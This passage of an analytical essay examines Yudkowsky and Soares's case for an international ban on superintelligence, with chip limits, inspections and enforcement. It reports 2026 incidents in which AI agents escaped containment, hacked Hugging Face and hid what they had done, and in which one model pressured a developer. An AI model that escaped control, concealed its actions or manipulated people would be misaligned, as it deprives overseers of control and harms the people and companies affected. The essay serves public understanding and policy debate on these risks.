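Events in 2026 gave plenty of support to the warnings in the conversation. Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) say in their anniversary post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and were attacking other companies by July. Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that about 700 of them hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that many tried to hide what they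 had done. In four incidents involving Anthropic, the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had set up the test wrongly and given it access.

"Careless" fairly describes a test that nobody has disconnected properly. It fits AISI's case less well, since AISI had left internet access on as a matter of policy. AISI has since dropped that policy and is adding live monitoring. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs with no live internet access, that its strongest models continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI introduced these measures after a further lapse, when a research model gained limited internet access and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to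 1 October. Yudkowsky was right at the time that companies trained AI on connected machines, but OpenAI has since gone some way towards isolating its training.

The incidents provide little evidence on whether humans are "secure" against a persuasive AI. Mythos 5 tried to pressure one software developer, who said no. A superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive.

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI and teaches at Stanford, isn't worried about extinction. In an interview titled *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he called the fear that AI will come alive, realise people are exploiting it and rise up "complete and absolute nonsense". Yudkowsky and Soares describe a machine that needs neither consciousness nor a grievance, so the fear he rejects isn't theirs. Kaplan does take nearer risks seriously, and wants people to worry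 about cybersecurity and product liability. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, but says agents are another matter. Somebody with his priorities could see the 2026 incidents as security failures with security remedies, and OpenAI's new rules as the right response.

According to Gioino, the Hugging Face attack gave Soares some hope, because people could see some of what he had warned about and nobody is known to have suffered lasting harm. The attack did win people over, including one who had been "distinctly underwhelmed" by the book and went on to write *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*.

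### Can they know the endpoint without the path?

When the guests were asked what had surprised them, one said that the trick to predicting the future is to pick easy questions. "The thing I could predict is the endpoint," he said, but the path had taken some zigzags. Gioino reports that Soares has made the same point about chess, saying he is sure he would lose to the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen but not sure which piece would deliver checkmate.

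The chess comparison assumes what the guests need to prove. We can confidently expect Carlsen to win because he has beaten many strong players and is certainly trying to win. Nobody has seen what a superintelligence can do, and critics doubt that it would work against us.

Yudkowsky has sometimes been wrong about how AI would develop. Ben Garfinkel notes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that around 2001 Yudkowsky's institute expected its own AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Yudkowsky volunteered another example to Harris. As late as 2015, he would have thought it ridiculous that people could get past a computer's security by confusing it with English sentences, as Captain Kirk does in Star Trek, but "real life went like that".

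Yudkowsky has had successes too. In 2022 he gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, twice the figure his fellow researcher Paul Christiano gave. In summer 2026 Luke (2026), who had taken part in a 2013 discussion with Yudkowsky, asked Claude to judge how well early writing on AI safety had aged. Claude wrote that in that discussion Yudkowsky was "simultaneously the most wrong and the most prescient person in the room". It also judged that a paper he drafted in 2006 got the problem mostly right and the technology mostly wrong. Luke hadn't checked these assessments.

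Mistakes about the technology should make the guests less sure of their forecast of extinction. People can often foresee a result without knowing how it will come about, but this forecast rests on a theory of what training does to a machine's motives, and the guests formed much of that theory before anyone had trained a language model.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, go further and say that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no testable predictions about systems weaker than a superintelligence, so nothing can count against it. When a chatbot is friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that its makers trained it to sound that way. The three answer that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. They have a stake in the question because they founded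 Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

They also argue that the misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite is human rather than alien, since blackmail and flattery are human habits and Hitler was a real person. One reader replied that this is little comfort, because a superintelligent human with selfish goals could be a disaster too. Another said that some dangers can't show up until models are very capable, and that when researchers demonstrate one, people dismiss the experiment as artificial.

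Barnett and colleagues wrote that people "rarely, if ever" catch AI plotting to kill everyone, and that is still true. The 2026 incidents also fit their picture of AI passing through a middle stage, when it is strong enough to sometimes resist control but weak enough for people to notice and make corrections. But the suspicious view of the cookies looks less absurd now that agents have broken into a company's systems and tried to hide it.

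The theory also isn't quite as empty as they say. MIRI's argument that training on long tasks makes AI persistent applies to weaker systems too, and Mythos 5 was persistent. Järviniemi and colleagues offer a milder explanation, that training puts too much weight on completing the task, though they admit their evidence is indirect. If they are right, changing what developers reward should improve the behaviour, even in models that don't suspect a test. If models keep finding new ways to misbehave after each correction, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares. In the public part of the episode, neither guest says what result would change his mind.

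Their forecasts about timing are also hard to test. In August 2025 MIRI said it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away, so almost any date in between would fit. Soares was more definite in October 2026, when he told an interviewer it was more likely than not that "we don't have a decade".

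## What do they want governments to do, and could it work?

The show notes for Making Sense list "how we might avoid an AI-driven catastrophe" as a topic, but nobody proposes anything in the public part of the episode. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky and Soares have said they want governments to agree to ban superintelligence worldwide, track the chips needed to build it, inspect the places that hold them, and, as a last resort, use force against anyone who tries to build it anyway.

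### Limits on chips and training

Developers need thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, to train a leading AI model. The plan starts with these chips because a government can find a building full of them more easily than a dangerous idea. The standard unit is Nvidia's H100, which cost about $30,000 in 2025.

The book's limit is eight of the best chips from 2024, as reviewers report, but it applies only to chips that nobody is monitoring. In the online supplement, under the heading *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that such a law would hamper a few people with interesting projects. They would still rather set the limit too low, because "erring too high means everyone dies". *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also on the book's website, doubles the limit to 16 chips.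 In a note there, eight chips are described as clearly safe and 16 as likely safe "for some time yet".

In November 2025 four MIRI researchers published a reworked version of this treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the United States and China in charge, each with a veto, because no agreement could work without them. They measure training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the single steps of arithmetic that a chip performs, and set three levels:

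- above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, nobody may train a model;
- between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, developers need approval and inspectors watch the training;
- below 10<sup>22</sup>, anyone may train without asking.

The ban starts at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for further training of existing models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train its V3 model, so under these limits nobody could lawfully repeat that training run, though people could keep using the model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it.

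At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. They could also use tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check whether the operator had described it truthfully. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips, and whistleblowers would get protection.

The plan would also ban some research, including work on better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Officials would interview researchers and might track where they work. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

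### What would happen to a company with 1,000 chips?

Suppose a company in a member country owns 1,000 H100s, worth about $30 million. Under the November draft, its government has 120 days to get them into a declared facility and register their type, location and serial numbers. The company must get permission before moving them again. It can't split them among a hundred offices to get below the limit, and a broken chip counts as working until officials certify that it has been destroyed.

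The company may go on running existing chatbots for its customers if inspectors can confirm that the chips are doing nothing else. Training is more restricted. At full speed, 1,000 H100s perform about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, so a training run on them would reach the banned level in about 12 days. A run a tenth of that size would be lawful if the company disclosed its code and data, used only approved methods, and got written permission from the American and Chinese inspectors on site, either of whom could refuse.

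A company with ten H100s could keep them in its own office. Even at full speed, the chips would take more than three years to reach the banned level.

Suppose the first company's government hides the 1,000 chips. Under the treaty on the book's website, another member can ask for a "challenge inspection", and if a majority of the governing council agrees, the government must open the site within 24 hours. If it refuses, other countries would normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. After that, they may sabotage the facility by hacking, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. They need credible evidence, but they don't have to prove that anyone meant to build superintelligence, because the treaty presumes that intent when unauthorised AI development breaks the training limits. Countries that never signed are possible targets too.

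### What would the time be for?

The halt would last until people can build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues say could take decades. They suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems and agree on which methods work, and once a cautious, internationally monitored project is ready to take over. Governments could use the time to prepare for mass unemployment and for the power that AI might give a few people. They think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might also be too short.

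They don't specify exactly what conditions would end the halt. If experts must agree that alignment is solved, a few who think like Yudkowsky could keep the halt going indefinitely. Researchers would also have to study mostly old or small models, which is a serious drawback if Kraus is right that each generation of AI could help make the next one safer. Scher and colleagues call relying on this "an irresponsible gamble".

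### Policymakers and salaries

In the public part of the episode, one of the guests, probably Soares, said he had spent years arguing with people in Silicon Valley, and quoted the saying that it is hard to convince a man of something when his salary depends on not believing it. He thought policymakers were easier to persuade because they had no such financial incentive.

Salaries probably explain some of the resistance. But a person with a financial motive can still be right, and the remark doesn't answer any of the three questions Kraus raised in Lawfare. Pinker, another sceptic, is a psychologist, not an AI developer. MIRI's staff have a financial motive too, since they earn their living by warning about AI.

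The explanation also fits badly with the views of some people in the industry, who accept much of the argument and still keep building AI. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reported that several current employees of AI companies had endorsed the ban. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, expects "an existential catastrophe for humanity" on the present course. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%.

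Soares gave a better account of people in the field nine days after the Harris episode, in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025), an interview with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He said many of them would prefer a halt but think it impossible, and that "everybody's alarmed and nobody wants to sound alarmist". On this account, whether a halt is feasible matters more than their salaries.

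The policymakers' reaction is also weak evidence. They risk nothing by saying in a private meeting that an argument makes sense, especially if no critic is there to answer it. Soares told Bateman that governments had little appetite for a halt, though he thought this was mostly because they hadn't noticed the problem.

### Would rivals cheat?

Bateman, who has taken part in talks about rules for cyber operations, said that such efforts very often get stuck on monitoring and enforcement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, likewise notes that an agreement's political prospects can depend on whether states can check each other's compliance.

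Soares replied that countries can sign a treaty and still watch each other. A country that stopped alone would gain little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let everyone else continue, somebody would probably catch up in a couple of years. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that the agreement could work even if some countries stayed out, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter outsiders.

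This is plausible for large data centres, and Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that big secret ones probably didn't exist yet. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Yudkowsky and Soares take as a model, has 191 parties, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. The world has survived those failures, but it wouldn't survive one superintelligence if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, so their agreement would have to work better than the nuclear treaty.

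### Could a strike start a war?

Bateman asked what would happen if North Korea, India or Pakistan broke the rules. Soares said that good diplomacy should prevent it from coming to that, and that sabotage should be tried before bombing. His example was Stuxnet, the computer virus that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's nuclear programme. Bateman pointed out that Stuxnet only delayed the programme, and that both countries later attacked Iran militarily.

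More fundamentally, Soares argued that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors and a superintelligence would not. He said countries should therefore make clear in advance that they fear for their lives, so that nobody mistakes a strike on a data centre for an attempt to overthrow a government.

That might persuade a country that shares the fear, but such a country has little reason to build the data centre. One that thinks the danger is imaginary would see foreign missiles landing on its territory. Treaty members promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but a nuclear power outside the treaty has made no such promise. The threat would deter many governments, but carrying it out would be most dangerous against those it failed to deter.

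### Would better algorithms defeat the limits?

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would need less than 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. Eventually, ordinary computers would be enough. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

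This is why the plan restricts research. The restriction makes the plan far more intrusive, because enforcing it means monitoring researchers as well as counting chips. Critics also worry that governments could misuse that power. Scher and colleagues concede the risk, but answer that the present course could leave the most powerful technology in history in the hands of perhaps one to ten people.

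A newer difficulty is that AI can now do much of this research itself. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. Their draft mostly leaves existing models in use. They said in 2025 that the draft would be enough "if implemented today" and kept those words in the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), but by December 2026 the claim looks too confident.

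### What would people give up?

Oren Cass, the conservative host of American Compass' *Is AI Really Going to Kill Us All?*, pressed both guests on how to weigh the downsides of stopping against the consequences of carrying on. Soares told Bateman that people could keep ChatGPT, self-driving cars and specialised medical AI. Bateman also asked why poorer countries should accept a freeze that leaves them at the bottom. Soares said they could still develop useful products, and that the United States could let them use its chips remotely.

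His answer understates the downsides of the halt. General-purpose models produced many of the mathematical results of 2026, and a halt in September 2025 would have prevented much of that work. Scher and colleagues are more candid, and list lost benefits, damage to industry and financial markets, and the loss of America's lead among the downsides.

Soares compares AI to a bridge with a 25% chance of collapsing, which any city would close. Drivers can usually take another road, but some patients may have no substitute for a medicine that AI would have discovered. A long delay is still well worth it if the chance of extinction is anywhere near 25%, and very hard to justify if it is one in a million. Whether the lost medicines are a good reason not to delay therefore depends on how strong the argument is that AI would cause extinction.

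### Where the idea stands in December 2026

No government has adopted the plan. The closest proposal in the US Congress is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for people who break the law and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It would also create a federal department to oversee AI and pause advanced development until the department had set rules.

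Yudkowsky and Soares want the pause to last until alignment is solved, which could be long after a department has written its rules. The bill is also an American law, so it could only direct the government to seek agreements abroad. It goes further than they do in one respect, by defining superintelligence to include AI that merely matches people across a broad range of tasks.

Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both houses and take control in January 2027, but President Trump could still veto the bill. Casar now prioritizes a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). That ban would cover part of what MIRI's research ban is meant to stop.

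Three other proposals would create a regulator that could test models and block dangerous ones, as Transformer explained in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. These proposals work only if evaluators can recognise a dangerous model in time, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't think anyone can be sure of that.

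Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". Neither leader announced a limit on training or a right to inspect the other's chips. But their governments had agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Scher and colleagues would begin with confidence-building measures like these and work up to a full agreement in stages.

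On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

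Altman and Brockman are asking companies to set limits that rise over time, while Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to impose a limit below the level of leading models in 2025. The companies don't yet agree on how to measure the limits. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate, but warned that developers could easily game perplexity and that it misses much of what makes a model capable.
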